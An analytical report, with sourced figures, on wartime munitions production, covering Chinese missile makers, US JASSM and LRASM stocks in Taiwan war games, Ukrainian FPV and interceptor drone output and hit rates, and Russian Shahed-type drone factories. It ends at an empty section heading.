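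Even so, SIPRI's figures do not show that missile production fell. CASC's decline came largely from delays to military satellites and launch vehicles, and SIPRI marks its estimate for the company as highly uncertain. CASIC, the other main missile maker, is missing from the ranking. *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-Producing and Military Services Companies, 2025* (Guiberteau Ricard, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese arms revenues recovered modestly in 2025, growing 3.2 percent. This was the slowest growth of any country listed, just behind the United States at 3.6 percent. Combined with the 2024 decline, it leaves Chinese revenues about 7 percent below their 2023 level.

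Lower prices explain some of the weakness in revenue. Rzeczpospolita's *Wydatki obronne rosną, a przychody firm spadają. Kłopoty chińskiej zbrojeniówki* (2026) describes a November study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank. CASC's defense revenue fell 14 percent after inflation between 2021 and 2025, although China's defense spending rose 32 percent over five years. Chinese suppliers used to receive their costs plus a 5 percent profit, so higher costs brought higher profits. In 2019 the government changed the pricing rules, and the military began to use more competitive bidding. A factory that delivered 10 percent more missiles at prices 10 percent lower would report 1 percent less revenue.

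The supplier figures and the group figures can both be right because they cover different companies, and suppliers are paid for sensors and motors before a finished missile reaches the military. Some contracts that the investigations delayed in 2024 may also have gone ahead in 2025. Missile orders probably picked up strongly in 2025, though nobody outside China can say with confidence by how much.

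### Where "five to six times faster" comes from

In 2023, Seth Jones of CSIS cited unnamed government estimates that China acquires weapons five to six times faster than the United States. The claim goes back at least to June 2022, and Fox News traces it to a speech in San Diego by Major General Cameron Holt, then head of Air Force contracting. Acquisition Talk's *China’s weapons acquisition cycle 5-6x faster than the United States* (2022) quotes the passage. Holt offered the figure "anecdotally" and applied it to acquisition, the whole process of developing and buying a weapon. A country could bring a new missile into service quickly and still make only a few.

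In July 2022, The War Zone's *China Acquiring New Weapons Five Times Faster Than U.S. Warns Top Official* described the Chinese military as acquiring new equipment five to six times faster than the United States. By January 2026, according to Asia Times, a Heritage Foundation report was using the same ratio for the rate at which Chinese companies produce munitions and other weapons. The ratio stayed the same even though it now described production instead of acquisition, which suggests that people were repeating Holt's remark and not making new estimates.

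The ratio looks too high even for development time. In The Diplomat's (2022) comparison of stealth fighters, China's J-20 entered service about six years after its demonstrator first flew, while the American F-22 and F-35 each took about 15 years, so China was about 2.5 times faster. The comparison covers only three aircraft and ignores how capable each was when it entered service.

Holt also claimed that China spends one dollar for every 20 that the United States spends on the same capability. By that measure, the $88.3 billion in Chinese arms revenues in 2024 would be equivalent to about $1.8 trillion in the United States, more than five times the $334 billion that American companies in the ranking earned. Counts of Chinese ships and missiles do not suggest a difference that large. China probably develops many weapons faster and more cheaply, but Holt's figures are poor evidence of how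 many missiles it makes.

### Purges, faulty equipment and inexperience

Corruption has affected the quality of Chinese weapons as well as the timing of orders. Erickson reports that the Rocket Force has suffered most from the removal of senior officers, and that investigators have also pursued executives at missile, aviation and shipbuilding companies. The Pentagon's report cites faulty lids on missile silos and, as a possible second case, a new submarine that sank beside its pier. In 2024 He Weidong, a top Chinese general who was later purged himself, criticized suppliers for delivering substandard equipment and officials for sending false reports to their superiors.

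These cases don't show what share of China's missiles would fail. The Pentagon thinks China has probably repaired the silos, and it warns against treating the purges as a lasting weakness, since they could eventually produce a more reliable force. In Aaj TV's *China’s military firms struggle as corruption purge bites, report says* (2025), SIPRI researcher Xiao Liang similarly expects that advanced Rocket Force weapons may be delayed but that investment will continue over the longer term.

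China's lack of combat experience may be harder to fix. The country has not fought a war since a brief conflict with Vietnam in 1979. The Pentagon expects China's military services to struggle to coordinate missile strikes and to check quickly whether each one worked. If they couldn't tell which runways were still usable, they would hit some of them again unnecessarily, wasting missiles and time.

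### How soon American missiles would run out

The best-known public war game on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan is CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), by Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham. Players fought an invasion set in 2026, and written rules based on past wars and weapons data determined the results. CSIS ran the game 24 times, changing the assumptions between runs. The invasion failed in most runs, but the United States and Japan lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft.

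Jones's January 2023 CSIS study of munitions used these games to estimate demand. American forces typically fired more than 5,000 long-range missiles in three weeks, including 4,000 JASSMs, 450 LRASMs, 400 Harpoons and 400 Tomahawks. The LRASM is a version of the JASSM that can find and hit a moving ship from far outside the range of most of the ship's defenses. The United States used up its LRASMs within the first week of every game.

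This result is more convincing because the game was played repeatedly, though every run shared some assumptions about how well the missiles work. In 2022, the Center for a New American Security ran a different kind of game, set in 2027, in which experts argued through one version of the war. It led to a long conflict, with neither side winning quickly. That supports the case for larger stockpiles, but one game can't show how likely any outcome is.

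Using 2026 stocks hardly changes the date on which the LRASMs run out, since the LRASM stock is small because of low past orders rather than the war with Iran. It makes a much bigger difference for the JASSM, the missile that American forces used most in the games. They fired 4,000 in three weeks, an average of 190 a day.

| JASSM stock | Missiles | Days at 190 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war with Iran, all versions (from CSIS's figures) | about 3,300 | 17 |
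| After the first 39 days, all versions (from CSIS's figures) | about 2,200 | 12 |
| After the first 39 days, extended range only (JINSA) | 1,500 | 8 |
| Extended range, outside the Middle East (JINSA) | 425 | 2 |

Deliveries since April have probably added a few hundred missiles, while the renewed fighting in July may have used some. The Pentagon could also fly missiles from the Middle East to the Pacific within days. But even the prewar stock would not have lasted the three weeks. Once the missiles ran out, American aircraft would have to fly closer to Chinese defenses, and the United States would lose more of them. The invasion could still fail, because American submarines and Taiwan's own anti-ship missiles would keep sinking ships.

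Attacking China's missile forces on land would draw on the same stock. Dahm describes a network of roads, tunnels and about 50 launch pads that China has built beside one DF-26 base. Hitting every target there and at the base would take more than 100 weapons. Hitting each one twice would take about 200, or 13 percent of the 1,500 extended-range JASSMs, and the launchers might be hidden in the hills instead. Analysts disagree about whether the site is for wartime use or only for training, and no other DF-26 base appears to have one like it.

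Interceptors would also run short. CSIS's late July estimates total 990 to 1,110 Patriot and THAAD interceptors. At two for each incoming missile, they could engage roughly 500 to 550, fewer than a fifth of China's 3,100 missiles with less than intercontinental range. Navy ships, Japan and Taiwan have their own interceptors, and many Chinese missiles would be aimed at places no American battery protects, so the result would depend heavily on where each side chose to fight.

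### How fast China would use its own missiles

China would have to divide its missiles among Taiwan, American bases in Japan and Guam, and ships at sea. An October 2025 report by Lyle Goldstein for the think tank Defense Priorities, cited by Asia Times, estimates that China could carry out thousands of strikes a day at first. Those strikes include drones, artillery rockets and bombs from aircraft. Rocket Force missiles could not make up most of them for long, because 3,100 missiles would last only about 15 days even at 200 a day.

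China would still need missiles after its first attack, partly to keep Taiwan's airfields closed. In a March 2026 report for the Stimson Center, another think tank, Kelly Grieco and Hunter Slingbaum modeled strikes on the island's runways with two older types of short-range ballistic missile. China could keep Taiwan's fighter bases closed for more than two weeks, and for nearly a month if it added long-range artillery. Five successful strikes could close every runway and taxiway at one major base, Ching Chuan Kang, but repair crews would fill the craters and China would have to strike again. Using PCH191 rockets for these strikes would be cheaper than using ballistic missiles.

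William Alberque, a former NATO arms control official, told CNN that China once thought it might need 5,000 to 10,000 missiles to defeat Taiwan, and that the estimate has risen sharply since Russia invaded Ukraine. CNN does not say how Alberque knows this. If he is right, the Rocket Force's 3,500 missiles fall well short of China's estimate, which would help explain the new factories.

Those factories could add few missiles in the first month of a war. The Heritage report estimates that China could raise output of some munitions by 150 to 250 percent within six to eight months of mobilizing. Scarazzato and colleagues report a comparable increase in Russia, where production of one version of the Iskander, a short-range ballistic missile, rose 180 percent, from 250 in 2023 to 700 in 2024. If China started from 440 missiles a year, growth in the Heritage range would bring its output to between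 1,100 and 1,540 a year, or about 90 to 130 a month. At 200 launches a day, China would use up a month of that production in less than a day.

Both sides would therefore fight the first weeks mostly with missiles they had made years before. In a year-long war, China's new plants could matter a great deal, because they could add more than 1,000 missiles while American orders placed at the start were still two years or more from delivery. China could also begin mobilizing several months before it attacked, though the extra shifts, rocket motor tests and shipments would give the United States some warning.

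## Small drones made in Ukraine

Ukraine has multiplied its drone output while at war, and it uses most of the drones soon after making them. Most of the growth came from FPV drones, small quadcopters that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, usually into the target. Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* (2026) puts FPV production at 3,000 to 5,000 in 2022 and about three million in 2025. American factories less than tripled their output of artillery shells over those years.

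### Output from 2023 to 2026

Ukrainian totals are easy to misread because some cover all drones and others only FPVs. The yearly series for all drones comes from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (2025) reports that the defense minister expected the army to receive three million FPVs by the end of 2025, nearly 2.5 times as many as in 2024. The 2024 FPV figure below is calculated from that ratio.

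| Year | All drones | FPV drones only |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | 3,000–5,000 made |
| 2023 | 800,000 made | – |
| 2024 | 2.2 million made | about 1.2 million delivered |
| 2025 | at least 4 million made | about 3 million delivered |
| 2026 | 7–10 million planned | capacity over 8 million; one estimate of 8–9 million made |

Output of all drones grew by a factor of 2.75 in 2024 and 1.8 in 2025, or five over the two years. This gives a doubling time of 2 × 0.693 ÷ 1.609 = 0.86 years, or about ten months. Growth slowed over the period, with the doubling time rising from about eight months at the 2024 pace to 14 at the 2025 pace. FPV output since 2022 has a doubling time of less than four months, but only because it started from almost nothing.

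Official plans for 2026 vary widely. In April, the Ministry of Defence was aiming for more than seven million drones this year (Wall, 2026, *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units*). By June, President Volodymyr Zelensky expected about ten million by the end of the year (Костенко, 2026, *Цьогоріч Україна виготовить близько 10 млн дронів, але можемо подвоїти цю кількість*). A month later, he said Ukraine already made ten million a year and that the next target was 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026* (2026) treats ten million as capacity. Output would be doubling every 15 months if Ukraine made seven million drones in 2026, or every nine months if it made ten million.

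The latest estimate of actual production comes from one well-placed person, Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament. He told РБК-Україна in late November that Ukraine would make eight to nine million FPVs in 2026 (*Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*, 2026). His estimate excludes bombers, fixed-wing drones and interceptors, so the total for all drones would be higher.

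Delivery figures offer a partial check. The state procurement agency supplied 2.4 million of the three million FPVs in 2025. On October 11, 2026, the ministry announced that FPV deliveries had grown almost 3.7 times, according to Укрінформ's *Із початку року Міноборони законтрактувало на 300% більше БПЛА* (2026), but did not give the period of comparison. (The headline of the report by Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, turned this into a 370 percent jump in production. A factor of 3.7 is a rise of 270 percent, and it applies to deliveries.)

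If the ministry was comparing the same months of each year, the 2026 figure depends on when the 2025 deliveries arrived. If they arrived evenly, the agency had supplied about 1.9 million FPVs by early October 2025, and 3.7 times that is almost seven million. If only half had arrived by then, the 2026 figure would be about 4.4 million. The ministry also put FPV contracts for 2026 at 54 percent above the 2025 total, which suggests the lower end of that range. Firsov's estimate is possible but looks high, while the plan for seven million drones of all kinds looks achievable.

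According to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), Ukrainian industry could make more than eight million FPVs a year as of January 2026, at least 2.7 times the number delivered in 2025. There is a similar gap between capacity and deliveries for the Tomahawk, but the Ukrainian capacity figure is less reliable. A workshop's capacity depends on staff time and the supply of parts, and 160 companies that each expect to get enough motors may be relying on the same supply.

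### How output grew so fast

An FPV drone is similar to a hobbyist's racing quadcopter. It has a frame, four electric motors, a battery, a camera, a radio link and a flight controller, the small circuit board that keeps it stable. The consumer market already supplied these parts in large numbers, mostly from China, so Ukrainian companies could begin by buying and assembling them. Assembly takes workbenches and soldering irons, whereas an artillery shell plant needs a specialized metalworking line.

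The Ukrainian state buys the drones but leaves most of the manufacturing to private companies, which make about 90 percent of FPVs. Just Security counts more than 500 drone makers, of which 40 to 50 lead the market. More than 160 companies make FPVs.

These companies had good reason to expand, because the drone industry went from losing over two billion hryvnias in 2022 to making a profit of 13.8 billion in 2024, on revenue of up to 100 billion ($2.3 billion). In the first half of 2026, the state procurement agency ordered drones worth 333.6 billion hryvnias (about $7.4 billion), twice as much as a year earlier, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Для війська за пів року законтрактовано БПЛА на 333,6 млрд грн* (2026).

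Combat units also order drones themselves. In late July 2025 the ministry launched DOT-Chain Defence, an online system that cut much of the paperwork between the units and the manufacturers. Units received 200,000 drones through it by the end of the year. At least another 400,000 FPVs reached the army that year without going through the procurement agency.

Certifying a new design takes weeks in Ukraine, while the standard process in the European Union can take years. Ukrainian engineers work alongside combat units, receive data on how their drones performed and send modified versions to the front within weeks. American and European contracts rarely let soldiers modify equipment without the manufacturer's approval.

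Some Ukrainian brigades rework up to half of the drones they receive before flying them. Just Security counts this as a strength, and the rework does let soldiers adapt to the latest Russian jamming. It also means many drones leave the factory unready for combat, so production totals overstate how many a brigade can use on arrival.

### How dispersal protects production

Spreading the work over many sites makes it hard for Russia to stop production by bombing factories. If 160 companies shared a capacity of eight million FPVs equally, each could make 50,000, and destroying one company's entire plant would cut national capacity by about 0.6 percent. The companies differ in size, but even if 45 leaders made 80 percent of the FPVs, losing an average one of them would reduce output by less than 2 percent. In the United States, by contrast, a strike on the Scranton plant would have removed a third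 of the shell bodies made in March 2026.

A small workshop is also harder to find than a missile plant, and a company can move its benches and tools to another building. Russia launched more than 54,000 Shahed-type attack drones at Ukraine in 2025, along with missiles, yet Ukrainian drone output rose by about 80 percent that year. This is only indirect evidence that dispersal protects production, because air defenses and secrecy also protected the workshops, and Russia aimed many of its drones at cities and power stations.

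Dispersal gives less protection against damage to things the workshops share. A long power cut can stop dozens of them at once. Russia cannot bomb the foreign factories that make imported parts, but a foreign government can cut off the supply. Ukraine has also begun to move some production abroad. British factories will make Ukrainian-designed interceptor drones under Project Octopus, and Germany plans to help mass-produce other models.

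### What limits the supply of usable drones

Much of the unused capacity reflects a shortage of orders. At $300 to $400 each, another five million FPVs would cost only $1.5 billion to $2 billion. But Ukraine put its total military needs for 2026 at $120 billion and expected to cover only half of that from its own budget and EU loans. FPVs also compete for funding with much more expensive drones. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Ukraine allocated around €30 billion to buy nine million drones in 2026, or about €3,300 each. That is roughly ten times the price of a basic FPV, so most of the money must go to larger models. Ukraine's long-range drones can cost up to $400,000.

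Foreign money has also arrived irregularly. The European Commission had indicated that the first payment from its new loan would cover drones, but the payment in June 2026 left them out, according to Kyiv Post's *First EU Ukraine Loan Payment Drops Drone Financing* (2026). The EU paid out €1.2 billion for drones and missiles on October 7. Powers reports that Ukraine had not yet used €15.4 billion of the EU defense support available to it by the end of the year. A small company cannot hire staff or order motors if the payment it is counting on may come four months late. Manufacturers also have to consider that Ukraine would need far fewer drones if the war ended. Exports could replace some of the lost orders, and Ukraine has opened ten weapons export offices in Europe.

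The supply of parts also limits production. Ukrainian factories make only a quarter of the flight controllers and 14 percent of the motors for the country's FPV drones, and China remains a critical supplier. Skilled workers are scarce too. More than 120,000 engineers and IT specialists have left Ukraine since 2022, and one large defense company in Kyiv has over 700 unfilled technical jobs.

Every FPV that attacks a target needs a warhead. If eight million of them carried one kilogram of explosive each, they would use 8,000 tonnes, enough to fill about 730,000 artillery shells of 155 mm caliber. Ukraine would have to obtain it while American and European shell makers were also trying to expand their supplies.

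Pilots may be harder to add than drones. Eight million FPVs a year is about 22,000 a day. If each crew launched ten a day, Ukraine would need 2,200 crews in action every day, and more to allow for rest and casualties. Pilots need training and practice, and they work close enough to the front for Russian drones to attack them.

Estimates of how many FPVs brigades use fall well short of deliveries. The Center for Eastern Studies, a Polish think tank, estimated that a brigade used several hundred a month but needed around 2,500. The three million delivered in 2025 were enough to give a hundred brigades 2,500 each per month. If each of those brigades used only 500 a month, together they used a fifth of deliveries. Specialized drone units probably took a large share of the rest, and deliveries may have been concentrated late in the year. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that many drones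 went to training, failed before takeoff or never reached the crews who needed them.

Most FPVs depend on a radio link, which the enemy can jam once it knows the frequency, so some drones are useless before anyone can fly them. Drones that trail a thin fiber-optic cable avoid this problem. When Euromaidan Press compared the two armies, about 15 percent of Ukraine's FPVs used fiber, versus 30 to 50 percent in some Russian units. AI guidance can also help by steering a drone over the last stretch after it loses its signal.

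FPV drones are a poor weapon to stockpile because both sides keep adapting. A new jamming method can make a model obsolete within about a month, and Ukrainian units sometimes wait months for equipment that is out of date when it arrives. By contrast, CSIS assumes that an American missile lasts 20 years. For Ukraine, the number of current-model drones that arrive each month matters far more than the number in storage.

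### How many drones hit something

Ukraine has unusually good records of what its drones hit. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) explains that soldiers upload video of their strikes to DELTA, the armed forces' battlefield software, and specialists at Brave1, a government technology program, verify it. They recorded about 105,800 hits in January 2026 and 257,264 in October. By November 19, the total for the year was over two million.

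Dividing these hits by the number of drones made gives a rough hit rate. If Ukraine makes 8.5 million FPVs in 2026, spread evenly over the year, the hits up to mid-November equal about 27 percent of production to that date. If it makes six million, the rate is 38 percent. In either case, most drones never produce a verified hit.

The true success rate per launch could be higher or lower than this ratio. Some drones are still in storage or crashed in training, which makes the ratio too low. Reusable bomber drones can each score many hits, which makes it too high for FPVs. The count also includes hits on Russian drones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026) gives 408,000 of those by October 22, which could be about a fifth of all hits.

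РБК-Україна's *Зростання в 9 разів* (2026) reports that crews had logged more than three million strike missions in DELTA by mid-October. The year's verified hits probably stood at around 1.7 million by then, which would imply a higher success rate, of more than half. But crews have less reason to log a failure than a hit, and the counts of missions and hits may cover different periods.

A hit does not always destroy the target. The ministry attributes more than 320,000 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded to the two million hits, about one for every six hits. In July it had reported 167,000 casualties from 800,000 hits, about one for every five, which implies roughly one for every eight of the next 1.2 million. One likely reason for the decline is that Russian soldiers now attack in smaller groups. Firsov says they came in groups of 30 to 50 early in the war and now come in groups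 of two to four. Ukraine may also be hitting more drones and equipment.

The National Security and Defense Council attributes 60 percent of Russian losses to FPV drones. The council has an interest in promoting these drones, and the evidence for casualties is much weaker than the evidence for hits, because a video can prove that a drone struck a trench without showing what happened to everyone inside.

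### FPV drones compared with shells and missiles

FPVs spread through the Ukrainian army in 2023 in response to a shortage of artillery ammunition, but they replace only part of what artillery does. The range and explosive figures in the table are typical values. The shell price is an estimate, calculated by dividing the $4.5 billion the U.S. Army spent on 155 mm production up to September 2025 by the about 1.25 million shells that its monthly production rates imply. Some of the money probably went into factories, so the shell itself may cost less.

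| | FPV drone | 155 mm shell | Long-range missile (ATACMS or Storm Shadow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $300–400 | about $3,600 | over $1 million |
| Range | up to about 20 km | about 20–30 km | hundreds of km |
| Explosive or warhead | about 1 kg | about 11 kg of explosive | warhead of over 200 kg |
| Guidance | pilot watching live video | none in the basic version | automatic, to a chosen target |

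An FPV drone is the cheapest of the three for hitting one vehicle or soldier. If one in four drones hits its target, each hit costs about $1,400. That is less than half the price of a single shell, and an unguided shell will usually miss a target that small. The pilot can follow a moving truck or fly the drone into the open door of a shelter. Because drones watch the front continuously, vehicles move at great risk within a zone about 20 kilometers deep.

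Shells are better at delivering a large weight of explosive. At $3,600 for 11 kilograms, a shell costs about $330 per kilogram delivered, while an FPV with a one-in-four hit rate costs $1,400 per kilogram. Shells also arrive within a minute or two, even in fog or high wind, and unguided shells can't be jammed. An artillery battery can keep an enemy pinned down for hours. An army with FPVs but few shells can kill soldiers in the open but will struggle to break up strong fortifications.

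Guided missiles reach targets that FPVs ordinarily cannot. The exception was Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, when Ukraine launched 117 FPVs from inside Russia at several air bases. Just Security puts the cost of the drones at $117,000 and the value of the more than 40 damaged or destroyed aircraft at over $7 billion. That cost excludes the long covert operation that brought the drones within range. Russia can guard its bases better against a second attempt. For regular long-range strikes, Ukraine uses larger drones, which have hit targets more than 1,500 kilometers from the front.

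### Interceptor drones

Ukraine also uses small drones to shoot down Russian ones. A Shahed-type drone costs Russia up to $50,000, and Ukraine cannot afford to fire an expensive missile at each of the tens of thousands that arrive every year. An interceptor drone is a fast quadcopter that a pilot steers into the attacker. One of the best known, the Sting, is made by the Ukrainian company Wild Hornets and costs about $2,500. Even if it took five Stings to bring down one Shahed, they would cost $12,500 in total.

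By early 2026 Ukrainian companies were making up to 1,000 interceptor drones a day, or 365,000 a year if sustained. Russia launched an average of about 150 Shahed-type drones a day in 2025, so there should be several interceptors for each, although crews also use them against reconnaissance drones. In February, interceptors accounted for 70 percent of the Shaheds shot down in the Kyiv region. One two-person crew destroyed 23 in a single engagement in March.

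Ukraine's national interception rate also rose, from 80.2 percent in December 2025 to 90 percent in March 2026 (Kossov 2026, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine’s interception rate climbs to 90%*). Interceptor drones probably account for much of the increase, but guns, aircraft, missiles and electronic jamming also contributed.

Russia responded with jet-powered drones. According to NV's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (2026), these cruise at 450 to 500 kilometers an hour and can reach 650 near the target, too fast for the interceptors Ukraine was making in large numbers. Gun crews have as little as six seconds to react to them, compared with about a minute before, according to Katola's *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (2026).

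The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) reports that Ukraine destroyed 4,859 of the 6,473 Shahed-type drones launched that month, or 75 percent. It stopped 89 percent of the conventional drones but only 66 percent of the jet-powered ones. Together, these rates imply that about 60 percent of the drones, or some 3,900, were jet-powered, up from 2,730 in September.

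A faster interceptor needs its own jet engine, which removes much of the price advantage. Serhiy Rakhmanin, a member of the Ukrainian parliament's defense committee, told NV that cheap turbojets cost $15,000 to $20,000, but certified ones good enough to catch such fast drones cost $45,000 to $100,000. Ukraine can make them only in small quantities. Its companies are trying several designs, and an improved Sting shot down its first jet drones in September. NV's *Ukraine to build about 400 units of new model* (2026) reports that Ukraine was testing five high-speed interceptors and expected to have about 400 of one model by the end of October. That is about one for every ten jet drones Russia launched that month.

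Some of the newer interceptors also depend on a foreign communications network. In November, new speed restrictions on Starshield, the military satellite service of the American company SpaceX, disrupted Ukrainian jet interceptors and the helicopter crews that hunt Shaheds. Kryzhanivska cites reports that every mission using the service failed after three days of the restrictions.

Just Security compares the $2,500 Sting interceptor with a Patriot missile that costs over $3 million and "does the same job," but that is true only against slow drones. The Sting, a quadcopter, cannot catch a ballistic missile, and the Armed Forces of Ukraine still describe ballistic missiles as a significant challenge. Cheap interceptors can free up Ukraine's aircraft, guns and short-range missiles for other targets, but Ukraine still needs Patriots to defend its cities against ballistic missiles.

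## Russian attack drones

Russia builds its long-range attack drones in a few large plants instead of hundreds of workshops. Most of the drones are versions of the Iranian Shahed-136, which Russia calls the Geran-2. This propeller-driven, one-way attack drone cruises at about 180 kilometers an hour. Russia has increased the weight of its warhead from about 50 kilograms to as much as 90, Black Country Radio reports.

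### From Iranian kits to a Russian factory

Russia could not make enough drones for its invasion of Ukraine, so in 2022 it turned to Iran. The first Shahed drones reportedly arrived by August of that year, according to CSIS's *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory*, a March 2026 study based on satellite images. Iran also agreed to help set up a factory in Russia by providing advisers, training, production equipment and a first supply of parts. Straight Arrow News' *Russia ramps up production on drones designed by Iran* values the deal at $1.7 billion.

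Russia chose the Yelabuga (or Alabuga) special economic zone in Tatarstan, about 1,100 kilometers from the Ukrainian border, for its attack drone factory. The site already had two unfinished buildings from another project, each 38,000 square meters. Trucks were delivering equipment by August 2022, and CSIS thinks regular production was under way by September 2023, 13 months later. By comparison, the American shell plant in Mesquite, Texas, took 18 months to open.

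In early 2023, Iran sent hundreds of disassembled drones for Russian workers to assemble. The original plan was for about 6,000 drones by August 2025. Iran would deliver 600 complete drones, and Yelabuga would make the airframes for about 1,300 more and both the airframes and major components for the remaining 4,000 or so. According to Vadym Skibitskyi, deputy head of Ukraine's military intelligence agency, by August 2025 Russia was making the airframe, the piston engine and the navigation system except for its chips (quoted in Romanenko 2025, *Ukraine's intelligence*).

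Between about March and September 2024, Russia added two production buildings to the factory, increasing the floor area of the first two by 55 percent. CSIS counts up to 116 buildings in the whole complex, but these include dormitories, warehouses and buildings whose purpose is unclear from satellite images.

Yelabuga drew its first workers partly from a nearby technical college, and students and foreign workers still help staff Russia's drone plants. In November 2025, Ukrainian intelligence said Russia planned to bring in about 12,000 North Koreans by the end of the year, at roughly $2.50 an hour for shifts of at least 12 hours. New housing at the site is consistent with that report, though images of the site cannot show who lives there. CSIS estimates that the finished blocks could hold about 20,000 people.

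A second plant, Kupol in Izhevsk, makes a similar drone called the Garpiya. Defence Blog's *Russia ramps up kamikaze drone production with Chinese help* cites company documents seen by Reuters that put Garpiya output at 2,000 in 2024 and project more than 6,000 for 2025.

### Output compared with launches

Russian drone totals often include both armed drones and decoys. Decoys such as the Gerbera are cheap foam or plywood drones that draw fire away from the armed ones, although some carry a small explosive charge. The launch totals below include both types unless otherwise marked in the table.

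| Period | Estimated output or plan | Launched at Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | order for about 12,000 Shahed-type drones | – |
| 2025 | about 30,000 attack drones a year (*New York Times*); plan for 79,000, including 45,700 armed (Ukrainian intelligence) | 54,538, including about 32,200 armed |
| September 2025 | up to 2,700 armed | 5,643, including 3,245 armed |
| April 2026 | – | 6,583, including 4,335 armed |
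| August 2026 | plan for 11,000 | about 530 jet-powered |
| October 2026 | about 2,000 jet-powered | 6,473, including about 3,900 jet-powered |
| All of 2026 | plan for 110,000, including 60,000 armed | – |

The launch figures for 2025 come from *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin 2026), a study for the Institute for Science and International, a Washington research group. They are based on the Ukrainian air force's daily reports, so they are independent of the production estimates but still come from a Ukrainian source. The air force began publishing the share of drones that were armed only in September 2025. For earlier months, Anokhin estimated that share at 59 percent.

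These counts support the lower estimate for 2025. *Russia Produces 30,000 Attack Drones Annually, Plans to Double Output* (Petriv, 2025) reports the *New York Times* figure of about 30,000 a year, close to the 32,200 armed drones launched. Russia probably missed the 2025 plan that Skibitskyi described. Meeting it would have left Russia with about 13,500 unused armed drones and 11,700 unused decoys at the end of the year, less any that it lost or used elsewhere, but *Russia has accumulated more than 6 thousand "Geran" drones for massive strikes* reports a later Ukrainian estimate of only 6,200 Gerans in stock in August 2026.

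Documents leaked from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, indicate that a carbon-fiber plant in Tatarstan could add 28,000 drone bodies a year by 2029, an increase of 78 percent (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia's secret drone math*). That implies current output of about 36,000 bodies a year, again closer to the *New York Times* estimate than to the plan.

Ukrainian intelligence reports that Russia plans to produce 110,000 drones in 2026, according to Litnarovych in *Russia Could Soon Produce 500 Shahed and Jet Drones Daily*. From that plan, the defense publication Defense Express projected that daily output would rise from 142 in January to 455 in December. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals Russia's plans to produce Geran and other attack drones* (Levytska, 2026) reports a target of 11,000 for August, or about 355 a day, which is roughly in line with that projection. In RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's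 missile plan is on track*, Skibitskyi gave both the July target and the actual output for one cruise missile, but for drones he gave only the August target.

The armed part of the 2026 plan looks achievable. Russia launched 4,335 armed drones in April, a rate of about 52,000 a year, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine*. April was a record month, so the true annual total may be lower, but Russia was also adding to its stock. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* cites a Ukrainian military source who thought the stock might have reached 10,000 propeller-driven attack drones by late September. The decoy target of 50,000 looks much too high, because Russia launched only about 2,250 decoys in April, little more than half the monthly rate it would need.

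If Russia makes 60,000 armed drones in 2026, and if its 2024 order for 12,000 excluded decoys, output will have grown fivefold in two years, doubling about every ten months. Ukraine's total drone output also doubled about every ten months between 2023 and 2025.

Launches have grown in bursts, rising from 2,629 in January 2025 to 6,297 in July but averaging only about 5,300 a month from October to December. Anokhin suggests that production had reached its limit or parts were short, and that a lack of trained operators for the newer camera-equipped drones may also have held launches back. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) counts 6,421 launches in November 2026. Its October count was about 8 percent below the Ukrainian military's, probably because it covers night attacks, so the November total may have been nearer 7,000, about 30 percent above the average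 for late 2025.

The largest production claims far exceed the number of drones launched. A worker at Yelabuga said on Russian television in 2025 that the plant could make up to 1,000 drones a shift, according to Ukrinform's *Russia can produce up to 2,700 strike drones per month*. One such shift a day would produce 365,000 a year, nearly seven times the number launched. In January 2026 Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's top commander, said that Russia planned to make 1,000 a day, according to Литвин (2026) in *РФ планує випускати 1000 безпілотників на добу*. Defense Express found no support for this in the intelligence estimates.

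### The change to jet engines

Total launches also don't show that Russia has shifted toward making jet-powered drones. It launched 180 of them in all of 2025 and 1,400 between the start of June and mid-August 2026, according to Daily News' *Виробництво реактивних "шахедів" у рф перевищило випуск звичайних "Герань-2"* (2026). Ukrainian intelligence estimated that Russia was making about 3,000 a month by August, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia builds 3,000 jet drones monthly to counter Ukrainian interceptors, HUR says*. The military source cited by UNITED24 Media put the rate at about 2,000 a month on October 1.

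Launch counts can help to choose between the two. *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November* (Myronyshena, 2026) gives about 530 launches for August and 2,730 for September. With roughly 3,900 in October, the three-month average is about 2,400 a month. Russia could have sustained that by producing 3,000 a month, or by producing 2,000 and drawing on stock. The November forecast in the title, made by Ukraine's prime minister, was too high. *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (h.ua, 2026) reports 1,126 jet drones in one late November week, a pace that would have produced only about 4,800 launches in a full month.

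### FPV drones and specialist units

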